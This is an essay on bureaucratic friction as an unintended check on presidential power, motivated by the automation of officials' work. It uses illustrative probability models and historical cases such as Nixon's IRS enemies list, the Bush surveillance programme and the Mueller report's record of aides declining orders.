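# Bureaucratic friction as a check on government, and what AI automation does to it

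## What is bureaucratic friction, and in what sense is it a check?

Bureaucratic friction is the delay, cost and resistance an order meets after a political leader gives it and before officials carry it out. Every large government has it. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on presidential power, Rozenshtein (2025) puts the United States federal bureaucracy at nearly three million employees in 400 agencies. A president usually has to work through them to get something done. Someone drafts a document, someone else looks up the facts, a lawyer reads the result, and an official the president has never met signs a letter or releases a payment.

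Political leaders tend to see this friction as an obstacle. Some legal scholars also see it as a protection, because an order that depends on many people can fail if any of them doesn't carry it out. They say friction can be a check, meaning anything that makes an unlawful or reckless use of power less likely to succeed, even if nobody designed it to. The argument matters more now that governments are starting to give officials' work to artificial intelligence, which may do it faster and without objecting.

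Friction is not always a check. If an agency needs six weeks to get emergency grants out after a flood, the delay is friction, but there is no abuse of power for it to prevent.

### An order to cancel grants

Suppose a president, angry after a week of bad press, tells the head of a grant-making agency to cancel the grants of every organisation that has criticised him. The agency funds a few thousand organisations, about forty of them have criticised him harshly, and the law forbids the government to punish them for it.

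Nobody can carry out the order as it stands, because it contains no names, grant numbers or date, and no reason that could go into a letter. Supplying these is staff work, which means the drafting, fact-finding and coordination that turn a leader's wish into an order that officials can execute. The agency head passes the matter to a deputy, a political appointee, who passes it to the programme office. Most people there are career officials, civil servants hired on merit who stay when the administration changes. One of them has to make the list of organisations. She needs a rule to decide whether to include a hospital whose chief surgeon wrote an angry column, or a university whose students marched. If she writes down the honest rule ("organisations that criticised the president"), she produces evidence against everyone involved.

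She can ask for the instruction in writing. She can report that all forty grantees have met their targets and that the files contain no grounds for cancelling anything. She can slow-walk the instruction, which means deliberately delaying it without openly refusing. Or she can have the list ready by lunchtime. Suppose it takes her nine days.

If the agency's rules require a lawyer's signature before it ends a grant early, the draft goes to internal legal review, where the government's own lawyers examine a proposed action before anyone takes it. The lawyer asks what the ground for cancellation is. If it is the criticism, he can refuse to sign and explain why in a memo, which makes it hard for anyone who received it to plead ignorance. He can also suggest a ground with a better chance in court, such as a change in the agency's priorities, which is more useful to the president and means that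 legal review can rescue a bad order as well as stop it.

The draft then goes to clearance, where other offices with a stake in the matter are asked to agree to it. The press office will have to explain the cancellations. The office that deals with Congress knows which grantees are in the district of a powerful committee chair. Another agency turns out to be paying half the cost of six of the projects. Any of these offices can object, ask for changes or fail to answer, even if it doesn't care about free speech. By now perhaps thirty people have seen the draft, up from three at the start, and any of them can call a journalist or a member of Congress.

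Next, a budget officer has to block the payments in the finance system and find out what should happen to the funds. She can insist on a signed authorisation before doing anything and ask her superiors awkward questions (which account? from what date? what about work the grantees have already done?).

Last, somebody has to write the forty letters, each giving a reason and signed by a grants officer. An officer who does not want to sign can decline, and the agency then has to find one who will. Once the letters arrive, the recipients can sue, and their lawyers will ask for the list, the legal memo, and the email requesting the instruction in writing. If the story leaked in the second week, those lawyers may have gone to a judge before the agency sent anything.

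Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by a group of legal scholars, gives several reasons why people along this chain might resist an order. The law protects subordinates from punishment at work if they refuse to break it, and a later administration may prosecute them if they go along. Their political and moral commitments can also make them balk at a legal order. The agenda also describes two effects beyond the agency. First, insiders can expose abuses, as they did with the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and Abu Ghraib. Second, resistance can give the courts time to act. A judge can forbid something only before it is done, and people who sue afterwards find a remedy harder to get, especially against the federal government.

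Some friction needs no motive at all. As Rozenshtein points out, officials may misread their guidance, or just not know what the president wants.

### Hurdles that someone designed, and the people who staff them

Some of the obstacles that held up the grant order were deliberate: the lawyer's signature, the clearance procedure and the authorisation for the budget officer. The others arose because people did the work, and people are slow, disagree with one another and talk.

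Formal approval rules and the friction of relying on people to do the work are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. Suppose the agency kept every required signature but filled its offices with people who answered within a minute, always agreed with the president and never told anyone about their work. The order would have all its signatures by the afternoon. If the agency instead dropped the rules on legal review and clearance but kept its current staff, the deputy would still have to find someone to make the list, which would still take days, and that person could still call someone about it.

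A designed hurdle, then, owes much of its effect to the person who administers it. Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, makes a similar point in *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review. He writes that isolated workers in cubicles who click "approve" maintain only formal human control. He wants to preserve institutions in which officials argue with each other, talk back to their superiors and stall decisions they oppose.

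Of the two, only the by-products are an unintended check. Whoever wrote the rule about the lawyer's signature wanted a lawyer to be able to stop things. When he stops the grant order, the rule is working, and a president who wants to be rid of it has to repeal it or break it, which other people can notice and contest. The government hired the programme official because it had no other way of getting lists made, and it regards the nine days she takes over a list as a drawback. No rule requires those nine days, so anyone who finds a quicker way of making lists can end them without repealing anything, and will believe, with good reason, that the agency now works better.

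The distinction between designed hurdles and other friction is not perfectly clean. A payment control that accountants devised to catch double payments may also happen to delay a vendetta. It still counts as a designed hurdle because it is written down and someone has to decide to remove it. Legal protection for officials who refuse to break the law is harder to classify, because a legislature designs the protection but cannot create the disagreement it protects.

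A more serious objection to the whole distinction draws on the sociologist Max Weber. According to scholars writing in Lawfare, he recognised that the bureaucracy's partial independence from political leaders is a structural feature of modern government and "not an incidental by-product" of its complexity. But a feature can be structural without anyone having intended it, as traffic jams are in large cities. The objection does establish that officials' independence has deep causes, so a president is unlikely to get rid of it by reorganising the government as long as human officials do the work.

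The essay in The Regulatory Review goes further and claims that the framers of the US Constitution assumed human institutions would naturally resist concentrated power. If so, they relied on this by-product when they designed the rest of the system, but never wrote it down. The claim is plausible, but the essay cites no passage from the founders to support it.

### Brandeis, Truman and Weber

A famous defense of friction in American law concerns friction between the branches of government rather than bureaucratic friction. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court affirmed the president's power to remove executive officials. Brandeis dissented, writing that the Convention of 1787 separated the powers of government "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power", and that it relied on the "inevitable friction" among three departments to save the people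 from autocracy. By departments he meant Congress, the president and the courts. His examples fit that reading, such as his observation that a president cannot fully execute the laws if Congress declines to create the necessary offices or to fund them.

In the grant case, friction of this kind would come from Congress attaching conditions to the money or a judge halting the cancellations, not from the official with her list. Quoting Brandeis in defence of slow civil servants therefore stretches his argument, though perhaps not very far, since the case was about dismissal. He argued that Congress may restrict the removal of inferior officers, and he ended by recalling that the founding generation thought it essential to protect the individual, "even if he be an official", from arbitrary power. An official whom the president cannot simply dismiss is better placed to say no, but that is an inference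 from Brandeis's argument, which he made in dissent.

Harry Truman came closer to the subject when he predicted how Dwight Eisenhower, the wartime general, would fare as president: "Do this! Do that! And nothing will happen." He added that the job would not be a bit like the Army, and that poor Ike would find it very frustrating. The remark became well known through *Presidential Power* (1960), by Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked for Truman. Truman was guessing, since he spoke before the election, according to the passage from the book quoted in BloombergQuint's *The 1960 Book That Explains Why Trump Is a Failure*.

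He seems to have guessed badly. Neustadt had to judge Eisenhower largely from the public record. In the 1970s scholars gained access to the files of Eisenhower's personal secretary, and Greenstein (2010), in *Standing Neustadt on His Head*, concluded from them that the old picture of Eisenhower as a political innocent was almost the reverse of the truth. Eisenhower set up a White House chief of staff, an office for relations with Congress and a special assistant to coordinate national security. He made his advisers argue in front of him, then made decisions with a handful of aides. He said publicly that disciplining Senator Joseph McCarthy was the Senate's business, but he privately played a central part in the campaign that led to McCarthy's censure in December 1954.

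Managing senators is different from getting a programme office to act, so none of this proves that the agencies readily carried out his orders. It does suggest that friction varies with the skill of the person giving the orders, and that good staff work can lower it. That is some reason for caution about the larger claim Rozenshtein builds around Truman's joke, that the real constraint on presidents has always been practical and not constitutional. Rozenshtein draws partly on his experience as a junior lawyer in the Department of Justice, where he found that decisions were scattered, information was confined to separate offices, and civil servants had great autonomy, mainly because nobody can supervise millions of people.

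Weber, writing in Germany in the early twentieth century, explained where such autonomy comes from. In *Bureaucracy*, he wrote that the political "master", whether a king, a parliament or an elected president, is a dilettante facing an expert when dealing with trained officials. Officials know the rules and the files, and they increase their advantage by keeping what they know to themselves. In the pure case, they are loyal to the purposes of the office rather than to a person. Weber also noticed that work by committee causes delay and compromise and makes an administration more independent of its superiors, a description that fits clearance fairly well.

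Yet Weber offers little support for treating friction as a check. He thought bureaucracy had conquered the world because it had so little friction, and he listed "reduction of friction" among its technical merits, alongside speed and strict subordination. He saw the individual official as a small cog who normally can neither start the machine nor stop it, and he thought whoever gains control at the top can make it work for him. An occupying enemy need only replace the top officials, and the offices carry on. When Bismarck resigned, he was surprised that the ministers he had trained to depend on him went on administering their offices undismayed.

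In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) argued that a civil servant may object to an order that seems wrong to her, but if her superiors insist, her honour lies in carrying it out as conscientiously as if she agreed with it. Without that discipline, he said, the whole apparatus would fall to pieces. His view may leave her some room to refuse an illegal command, because he was speaking of orders that seem wrong, which is a wider class than unlawful orders, and he held that modern officials obey because they believe in legal rules. Read most plainly, though, it requires the programme official to protest once and then make the list.

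Software that could produce the list in a minute would save the agency nine days. Whether it would also remove a check depends on how much of the checking came from the delay and from the person doing the work. A separate question, which predates the software, is whether officials have stopped unlawful orders often enough for losing that check to matter.

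## How can delay and dependence on many people stop an order?

An order can fail because someone needed to carry it out refuses. It can also take so long that a court blocks it, a newspaper reports it or the leader reconsiders before it is carried out. Reviewers can insist on written reasons that nobody wants to sign, and people who know about the order can tell outsiders. These mechanisms operated together in the grant case, but each depends on different conditions, and a leader who gets around one may still face another.

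### Leaders as principals, officials as agents

Principal-agent theory deals with cases where one person (the principal) arranges for another (the agent) to do something that benefits the principal but burdens the agent, and can't enforce the arrangement perfectly or without expense. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, a 1989 article by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast on how American politicians control agencies, gives this definition and the standard remedy, which is to reward the agent according to results and to spend money on monitoring. Both are difficult in government. A president who wants to cut off grants to his critics can't easily pay a grants officer for each critic she cuts off, and he has far too many employees to watch.

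*Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, by Brehm and Gates, describes three options for an official. She can work, by putting effort into what her superiors want, shirk, by putting in less effort than she could, or sabotage the policy, by putting effort into making it fail. Slow-walking may be either shirking or sabotage. A supervisor who sees only that the list is late can't easily tell whether the official was shirking, sabotaging the policy, or working on a list that was hard to make.

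Brehm and Gates combined formal models and computer simulations with surveys, observational studies and administrative records of public employees. They concluded that how hard bureaucrats work has little to do with their supervisors' power to coerce them. The nature of the job, their colleagues and the members of the public they serve all matter. This suggests that threats are a poor way to get a list made faster. But the finding concerns everyday effort, and it may not apply to an official who could lose her job over one order that the president cares about.

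To the principal, an official who refuses to break the law is the same kind of problem as one who avoids work. The theory seems less one-sided when there is more than one principal. McCubbins and his co-authors treat the agency as the agent of the coalition that passed the law, which includes members of Congress and the president of the time. On this view, the official who stalls the grant cancellations disobeys the current president but obeys the coalition that outlawed the retaliation. They predict that Congress will keep trying to protect agencies from undue presidential influence, because the president appoints the people who run them.

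### Refusal by someone whose work the order requires

McCubbins and his co-authors call the points in a process where someone can kill a policy "veto gates". The grants officer's signature is a formal veto gate. The programme official who makes the list controls an informal one, which lasts only as long as nobody else can make the list.

Subordinates may refuse an order because they fear being punished for carrying it out. A Lawfare piece discusses a hypothetical from Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders a Navy SEAL team to assassinate a rival. Even if the president were immune from prosecution, the team would have a legal duty to refuse. The piece quotes the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who calls the threat of criminal sanctions for subordinates "a very powerful check". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment*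 that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces.

How much protection this gives depends on how many people the order requires. Suppose an order requires the work of twenty people, and each independently refuses with probability 0.05 (an illustrative figure, not an estimate of how real officials behave). The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the order requires only three people with the same probability of refusing, the chance is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%.

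*Implementation*, a book by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, applies the same reasoning to lawful programmes. It follows a federal agency's troubled efforts in Oakland, California. A programme needs a clearance at every decision point, and Pressman and Wildavsky calculated that its chance of success falls sharply as those points multiply, even when conditions are close to ideal. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander 1989) tested the model and found that the result depends on its assumptions, that the probabilities have no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special case of how programmes are carried out. These criticisms also apply to the 64%, and two of the assumptions behind that figure are especially doubtful.

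One assumption is that a refusal is final, but the leader can usually find somebody else. Suppose he can replace the first person who refuses at each post, and the replacement also has a 0.05 chance of refusing. A post then blocks the order only if both people refuse, which has probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. With twenty posts, the chance of a block is 1 − 0.9975^20, about 5%. He can also ask the same person again, combine several approvals into one signature, or trim the order until the objectors agree.

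The other doubtful assumption is that officials decide independently. Officials in an agency have the same boss, read the same news and worry about the same layoffs, and if Brehm and Gates are right, they also follow each other's example. Suppose nobody would refuse in four political climates out of five, and each person would refuse with probability 0.25 in the fifth. Each person's average probability of refusing is still 0.05, but the chance that at least one of the twenty refuses is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.75^20), or about 20%. Adding more people can't raise it above 20%, because nobody would refuse in the other four climates.

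| Chance that refusal blocks the order (illustrative) | 3 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Independent refusals, no replacement | 14% | 64% |
| Independent refusals, each refuser replaced once | 0.7% | 5% |
| Shared climate, no replacement | 12% | 20% |
| Shared climate, each refuser replaced once | 4% | 14% |

The last row shows that shared attitudes make refusal much less effective when nobody is replaceable, but more effective when everybody is, because in the fifth climate the replacement may well refuse too. An office full of objectors is harder to replace than a lone one. Kulveit and his co-authors similarly point out that soldiers and police can refuse as an organisation as well as individually. The table assumes that replacements come from the same pool as the people they replace, so a leader who brings in loyalists from outside will do better than any row suggests.

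Adding people can also make each of them less careful. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article on protecting nuclear sites, Scott Sagan warns that hiring more guards can make a site less secure for three reasons: one fault may disable every guard at once (common-mode error), guards may leave the work to each other (social shirking), and people who feel safer may take more risks (overcompensation). In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses, including common-mode error.

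A programme official could easily assume that the lawyer will catch anything illegal, while the lawyer assumes that the official would have objected if the files looked wrong. If twenty people rely on each other in this way and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 18%. That is only slightly higher than the 14% chance with three people who each have a 5% chance of refusing.

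### Delay that lets something else arrive

Replacing someone who refuses an order takes time, and the delay may do more to stop the order than the refusal did. Delay helps only because of what can happen in the meantime. A judge may issue an injunction, a reporter may get the story, or a committee chair may start asking about a grant in her district. The president in the grant case was angry after a week of bad press, but a month later he may not care what a surgeon wrote in a column.

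Suppose, again for illustration, that an outside check takes 30 days on average to arrive, and that it has the same chance of arriving each day if it hasn't arrived already (an exponential distribution). The chance that it arrives within t days is then 1 − e^(−t/30). The check has about an 86% chance of arriving in time if the order is delayed by 60 days, but only about 6% if the delay is 2 days.

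If the programme official's nine days were the only delay, they would give about a 26% chance of stopping the order. If the order would already take sixty days, the extra nine would raise the chance from 86% to 90%. So in this model the first days of delay add the most protection, and slowing down an already slow agency adds little.

Real courts need a minimum amount of time to act, which an exponential curve leaves out. Somebody has to learn of the order, find a lawyer and file a case, and a judge has to read it. If those steps take at least a week, a 2-day delay gives the court no chance to stop the order.

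A refusal can also delay an order that it cannot block. In the independent case, on average one of the twenty people refuses. Suppose the leader can always find a willing replacement but needs thirty days each time, handles the refusals one after another, and faces no other delay. An outside check still arrives in time with probability 1 − (0.95 + 0.05e^(−1))^20, about 47%, so officials who know that the leader can replace them may still have a reason to refuse.

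*Deadlines In Administrative Law* (2020) describes the timing of agency action as a basic means of controlling agencies that scholars had largely neglected. A president who wants the letters out by Friday is using timing to speed an agency up. Congress has used it to slow agencies down, by requiring them to publish many proposed rules and take comments before adopting them. According to *Strategic Avoidance and Rulemaking Procedures*, some social scientists, including McCubbins and his co-authors, hold that this procedure gives politicians valuable time to bargain. It also takes staff time and delays every rule that goes through it, including the good ones.

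Acting early matters because finished actions are hard to undo, through legislation as well as in court. McCubbins and his co-authors show this with a simple model in which the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to a new law, with no veto overrides. Once an agency departs from what a law intended, its action becomes the new status quo, and any one of the three who prefers it to the original bargain can block a correction. A president who ordered the grants cancelled would presumably veto a bill restoring them. The model covers a single round of play, and McCubbins and his co-authors accept that repeated dealings may turn out differently.

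Delay helps outside checks only if someone outside the government knows about the order. If it stays secret, a court has no chance of stopping it, whether the delay lasts 60 days or 600. Suppose there is a 10% chance that outsiders ever find out, and that if they do, they find out at the start. A 60-day delay then brings in an outside check about 9% of the time, and no delay can raise that above 10%. The same kind of limit applies if outsiders know but can't act, because no court will hear the case or the leader's party controls the legislature and supports him. Delay can still give the leader time for second thoughts, since he knows about the order from the beginning.

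### Review that forces officials to give reasons

Review produces documents that outsiders can use. Even a made-up reason for cancelling a grant helps them, because they can compare it with the files.

The United Kingdom has a clear version of this for public spending. The career official who runs a department, called the permanent secretary, is also its accounting officer and answers directly to Parliament for its money. The Institute for Government, a think tank, lists four tests that spending must meet: regularity (roughly, whether the department has the authority to spend the money), propriety, value for money and feasibility. If a minister wants to go ahead with spending that fails a test, the accounting officer must request a written instruction. Since 2011 the government has normally published these instructions, which it collects under the title *Ministerial Directions*, unless the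 matter has to stay confidential.

A direction lets the spending go ahead, but it makes the minister responsible instead of the permanent secretary, whose objection becomes public. Peter Riddell, then the institute's chief executive, told Civil Service World that "a long period of vigorous argument" comes before a direction. The permanent secretary wants the direction as protection when a parliamentary committee asks about the money.

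Officials' objections probably have most of their effect before a minister signs a direction, which is a formal order to proceed despite them. The Institute for Government (2021) reports that ministers whose officials warn them about a policy will normally look for another option. A minister who backs down issues no direction, so a count of directions misses the cases in which review worked best. The institute counted 19 directions in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, against an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. Ministers were overriding objections more often, but the count doesn't show how many plans they dropped.

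The rule is stricter for illegal spending. A minister who gives a direction can take the blame for wasting money, but *AOs survival guide* (2015), a handbook for accounting officers, tells them never to breach their legal obligations, even when they have a direction.

American law relies more on records than on signatures. When Congress revised the Clean Air Act in 1977, it required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep a more detailed written record of its rulemaking and to explain its intentions and reasons more clearly. Judges can strike down arbitrary rules, and such a record gives them evidence to review. But reviewers can also produce documents that protect a bad order. The legal scholars in Lawfare worry about the growing use of opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, to effectively immunise legally dubious actions. An official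 who has such an opinion has less to fear from carrying out the order and is therefore less likely to refuse.

### Disclosure by people who know

Everyone who handles an order also learns about it. About thirty people had seen the draft in the grant case before any money stopped. If each of them independently had a 2% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one would do so is about 45%. With three people it is about 6%. (These figures are illustrative too, and a shared climate of fear would lower them.)

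Replacing officials does much less to prevent disclosure than to overcome refusal. A leader can fill the post of an official he removed for refusing, but that official leaves knowing what he asked for, and he has to tell her successor too. Each replacement adds someone who could talk, and the dismissed official may have little reason to keep quiet.

The threat of prosecution is weaker than it looks, at least for classified information, because the government rarely enforces its laws against leaks. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2013), Pozen argues in *The Leaky Leviathan* that this is partly because violators are hard to punish and partly because "key institutional actors share overlapping interests" in a permissive culture. If he is right, this tolerance depends partly on what powerful people gain from it, so it may offer little protection to an official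 whose leak would embarrass them.

Disclosure changes who has to watch the agencies. McCubbins and his co-authors contrast two kinds of oversight. In one, politicians investigate agencies themselves, which takes up their own and their staff's time. In the other, they wait for the people a programme serves to raise a "fire alarm" when something goes wrong. The forty grantees would be good at this because each has money at stake and most can find a lawyer, but without a leak they can't raise the alarm until the letters arrive.

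### The conditions these mechanisms depend on

Officials can stop an order by refusing to carry it out, even without outside help, but the conditions are hard to meet. They have to be independent enough of the leader and of each other that one threat doesn't make them all comply, and they have to be hard to replace. Training a successor may take months, or the only people with the right skills may be friends of the official who was removed. If the leader can easily find willing substitutes, an order that needs twenty officials is only slightly harder to carry out than one that needs a single official.

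When people who refuse an order are easy to replace, the order will go ahead unless someone outside intervenes. Outsiders have to learn of it while there is still something to prevent, preferably with documents to prove it. A court, legislature or other body must also be able and willing to act. McCubbins and his co-authors stress that a fire alarm deters an agency only if its overseers can undo what it did or punish it, and they give reasons why agencies may not find threats from Congress credible.

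Officials can make an order more visible by leaking it or insisting on a paper trail, but they can't give a court the power to help. The scholars in Lawfare also say that preliminary injunctions against government policies have become harder to get, and they count this among the recent strains on American checks and balances. If they are right, the same sixty days of delay protect people less than they used to, even if officials behave exactly as before.

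## Which orders has friction stopped, and which has it let through?

Nobody has measured how often officials refuse unlawful orders. The evidence is a few well-documented cases, most of which became public through scandals, and one large archival study of executive orders, which are presidents' formal written directives to agencies. In these cases, people inside the US government stopped things a president wanted, but the same agencies, and sometimes the same people, also let similar things through.

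### Nixon and the tax service

Richard Nixon resented the way the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had investigated Republicans under Kennedy. It had audited his own returns in 1963. *Nixon Sought IRS as Weapon* (Government Executive, 1997) quotes a White House tape on which he said he wanted a commissioner who would pursue "our enemies and not go after our friends". He fired Commissioner Randolph Thrower, who had resisted the administration's attempts to order audits of its opponents, and replaced him with Johnnie Walters in 1971. The publication Tax Notes says that Walters got the job because of an assurance from Attorney General John Mitchell, and that people expected Walters to be a pushover.

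On 11 September 1972, eight weeks before the presidential election, White House counsel John Dean gave IRS commissioner Johnnie Walters a list of hundreds of people to audit. Many had worked for or given money to Nixon's Democratic opponent, George McGovern. Time's *More Evidence* recounted that Walters told Dean acting on the list would be "disastrous" and took it to his superior, Treasury Secretary George Shultz. By Walters's account, Shultz looked at it briefly and told him to do nothing, so Walters locked it in his safe. Dean reported this to Nixon almost immediately and kept pressing, but Walters and Shultz still refused. The following year, Walters gave the list to congressional investigators.

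This is about as clear a success for friction as any on record. A congressional committee investigated for six months and found no evidence of harassing audits against the 575 taxpayers on the list, according to Feinsilber's UPI report, *Investigation Indicates IRS Resisted Political Pressure*. Nixon had tried the obvious remedy of replacing an official who refused, but the replacement refused too. Delay also helped Walters, because audits of McGovern's donors would have been worth much less to Nixon after the election.

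Feinsilber notes that Walters never complained to the Justice Department about the pressure. Friction wasn't the only reason that the White House's plans against its enemies weren't carried out. Edwards, in an account for History.com, lists federal contracts, litigation and prosecution among the other weapons the White House had in mind, but says there is little evidence that it tried most of them.

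The tax service also gave way on other requests. Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman wanted agents to interview Larry O'Brien, the chairman of the Democratic National Committee, again before the election. They did, and reported nothing damaging. Ehrlichman then telephoned Walters on 29 August 1972 to complain about "your foot-dragging tactics", as Time quotes him. Walters was offended enough to tell Shultz that he would give up his job whenever Shultz liked.

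Friction did not stop a larger effort at the IRS, where a Special Services Staff targeted political individuals and groups for investigation. According to AARC's *Volume 3*, an archive's summary of congressional hearings on the agency, the staff listed 8,000 individuals and 3,000 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the American Library Association and Head Start, a programme for small children. That is about nineteen times as many names as Dean's list had. The agency also passed tax information to the FBI to help it target domestic dissidents.

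Dean's list went from the White House to one man in an election year, and he could see immediately what it was for. The Special Services Staff, by contrast, had an office, a budget and a routine. An employee who opened a file on the Library Association was doing her assigned job, and she had no single moment at which to refuse. If officials resist mainly when an order looks unusual, an administration can avoid much of the friction by creating a department to carry out the abuse as routine work.

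### A retaliatory strike that never happened

On 14 April 1969 North Korean fighters shot down an American reconnaissance plane over international waters and killed all 31 people on board. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wanted to retaliate militarily. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, did not think the United States was ready for what might follow.

The strike did not take place, and Laird never had to refuse it. History News Network, drawing on an official history by Richard Hunt, describes how he delayed, presented studies, and halted the extra surveillance flights that commanders needed to gather intelligence for it. He cited a Pentagon logistics study and told Nixon he doubted the country could handle a major confrontation in Korea.

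Slow-walking usually just uses up time, but stopping the flights also took away something the strike depended on, so the delay itself created a reason for more delay. Laird also had the advantage that Weber attributed to officials over their political masters, since the president had no logistics study of his own to set against the Pentagon's.

The lesson of the case is less clear. Nothing in the account suggests that a strike would have been illegal, so the argument for Laird has to be that it would have been reckless, which nobody can check. Nixon may also have cooled off on his own. The account comes from the historical office of the department Laird ran, though that office would probably find a secretary's obstruction of a president more embarrassing than admirable. Anyone who thinks the strike was a good idea can read the same facts as an unelected official overruling an elected one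 by withholding reconnaissance.

### Two and a half years of approvals

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised intelligence agencies to collect information in ways that five inspectors general later called "unprecedented". Their 2009 report describes how one department's internal review of the programme failed for a long time, then suddenly succeeded.

Friction failed at first, as neither the legal opinion nor the attorney general's signature slowed the programme. John Yoo, a deputy assistant attorney general, wrote the legal memos that defended it. His boss, Attorney General John Ashcroft, approved the activities for two and a half years. According to WBUR (2009), Ashcroft didn't learn until March 2004 exactly what he had been approving beyond wiretapping.

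The main change in 2004 was in who read the file. According to Federal Times' *Declassified*, the government reluctantly asked more people for opinions, and they found new problems and questioned the original legal position. Then Ashcroft fell ill and went into hospital. On 5 March Jack Goldsmith, of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote a memo to James Comey, the deputy attorney general. Goldsmith advised that there was a "clear basis" for treating Ashcroft as absent or disabled, which would let Comey act in his place. A copy went to Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel.

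Gonzales rang Goldsmith later that day. The *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program* records that Gonzales wanted a letter stating that Yoo's earlier opinions "covered the program". One of Goldsmith's colleagues told investigators that Gonzales was asking only for confirmation of what the old opinions had concluded, not for a new opinion that the programme was legal. The White House wanted to preserve a permission it already held, and a letter about old memos would have been much easier for Goldsmith to give than a new opinion under his own name.

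The dispute ended in a confrontation in Ashcroft's hospital room. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps* reports that Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, threatened to resign because they believed the programme was illegal. Federal Times reports that authorisation soon moved to the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance, and that this headed off the resignations.

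The officials who objected obtained a sounder legal footing and an outside judge, but they did not stop the surveillance altogether. Congress later legalised some of the activities, and in 2009 the inspectors general were still urging careful monitoring of what they produced. The objections also came two and a half years late, and most of the leads the programme had generated had no connection to terrorism.

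### Instructions to curb the Russia investigation

Comey and Mueller turn up again thirteen years later. In 2017 Comey was the FBI director and was overseeing an investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. President Trump dismissed him, and the acting attorney general for the investigation then appointed Mueller as special counsel, a prosecutor with some independence from the department, to take it over. Mueller (2019), in *Report On The Investigation Into Russian Interference In The 2016 Presidential Election*, describes a series of attempts by the president to influence the inquiry, including these:

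| When | What the president wanted | Who had to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | A letter saying he had not told Michael Flynn, his former national security adviser, to discuss sanctions with the Russian ambassador | K.T. McFarland, deputy national security adviser | She declined, because she did not know whether it was true |
| May 2017 | Comey's dismissal | The president himself | He dismissed Comey |
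| 17 June 2017 | The special counsel's removal | Donald McGahn, White House counsel | McGahn did not make the call and decided he would sooner resign |
| 19 June 2017 | A speech by Attorney General Jeff Sessions limiting the inquiry to future elections | Corey Lewandowski, a former campaign manager, then Rick Dearborn, a White House official | Lewandowski passed the message to Dearborn, who did not deliver it |
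| Summer 2017 | Sessions's resignation | Reince Priebus, White House chief of staff | Priebus said he would get it and did not |
| Early 2018 | A record denying that the president had ordered the special counsel's removal | McGahn | He refused |

Mueller concluded that the president's efforts to influence the investigation were "mostly unsuccessful" because the people around the president "declined to carry out orders or accede to his requests" (quoted in AP, 2019).

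Few of them refused the president to his face, but some slow-walked his orders. When he asked about the Sessions message a month after dictating it, Lewandowski told him that he would deliver it soon. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Mueller* reports that Priebus promised to obtain Sessions's resignation with no intention of doing so. Priebus later told the president that it was impossible because the two officials below Sessions would leave too.

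Firing Comey was the one item on the list that Trump could do without anyone's help, and it went through. He had decided to fire Comey before he heard from the Justice Department, and the White House then presented the department's recommendations as the reason. The firing did him little good, because Mueller's appointment followed within two weeks. But the public reaction and the new investigation that hurt him both came after the firing.

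The legality of the blocked instructions is still unsettled. Mueller accepted the Justice Department's view that a prosecutor cannot indict a sitting president. He made no finding that the president had committed a crime, but said he was not exonerating him either. It's also unclear how much each refusal mattered. If McGahn had made his call, Mueller's removal would still have required the agreement of the acting attorney general, who was one of the people Priebus expected to resign if Sessions left. The president could also have made the call himself. Two days after McGahn failed to make it, the president turned to a private citizen instead, which suggests he preferred not to give the order openly to the official responsible.

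### What happens to executive orders

Scandals are a poor sample of the orders that friction has stopped or let through. Andrew Rudalevige, a political scientist at Bowdoin College, has come closest to a systematic sample in *By Executive Order*. He uses files from the presidential libraries and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, to examine more than 500 orders issued since the 1930s and more than 200 others that officials negotiated but no president issued. He finds that bureaucratic resistance can stall and even prevent what a president wants.

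The procedure resembles the clearance stage in the grant case, but involves the whole executive branch. Rudalevige (2020) describes the steps in *Central Clearance as Presidential Management*. Someone in an agency or the White House proposes an order. OMB sends the draft to every agency that might care about it and collects their comments, which range from fierce opposition to what he calls "baffled apathy". The drafters revise it, sometimes several times. The Office of Legal Counsel certifies its "form and legality". OMB then sends the president the text with a memo explaining any remaining objections. Franklin Roosevelt strengthened the procedure in 1936 by directing that any order the budget director or the attorney general had disapproved should not reach him without a statement of the reasons.

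An order on environmental risks to children's health took about eight months from proposal to signature, even though President Clinton supported it and nobody seems to have thought it unlawful or reckless. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed it in a memo in August 1996 and sent OMB a draft in January 1997. Some seventeen agencies and White House offices became involved. Every agency said it favoured protecting children, but they objected to the mechanisms, and by 1 April meeting notes recorded that the drafters had already "weakened" the text. Clinton then asked for the burden to be eased a bit further, and he signed the order on 21 April.

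*Pluralizing the Executive*, Rosenblum's review of the book, reports that the president's staff unilaterally drove only about 20% of these orders, while line agencies largely formulated more than 40% with little presidential involvement. So for a large share of the sample, an agency wanted the order and clearance gave the president's staff and the other agencies a chance to examine it, rather than a president pushing the order through a reluctant bureaucracy.

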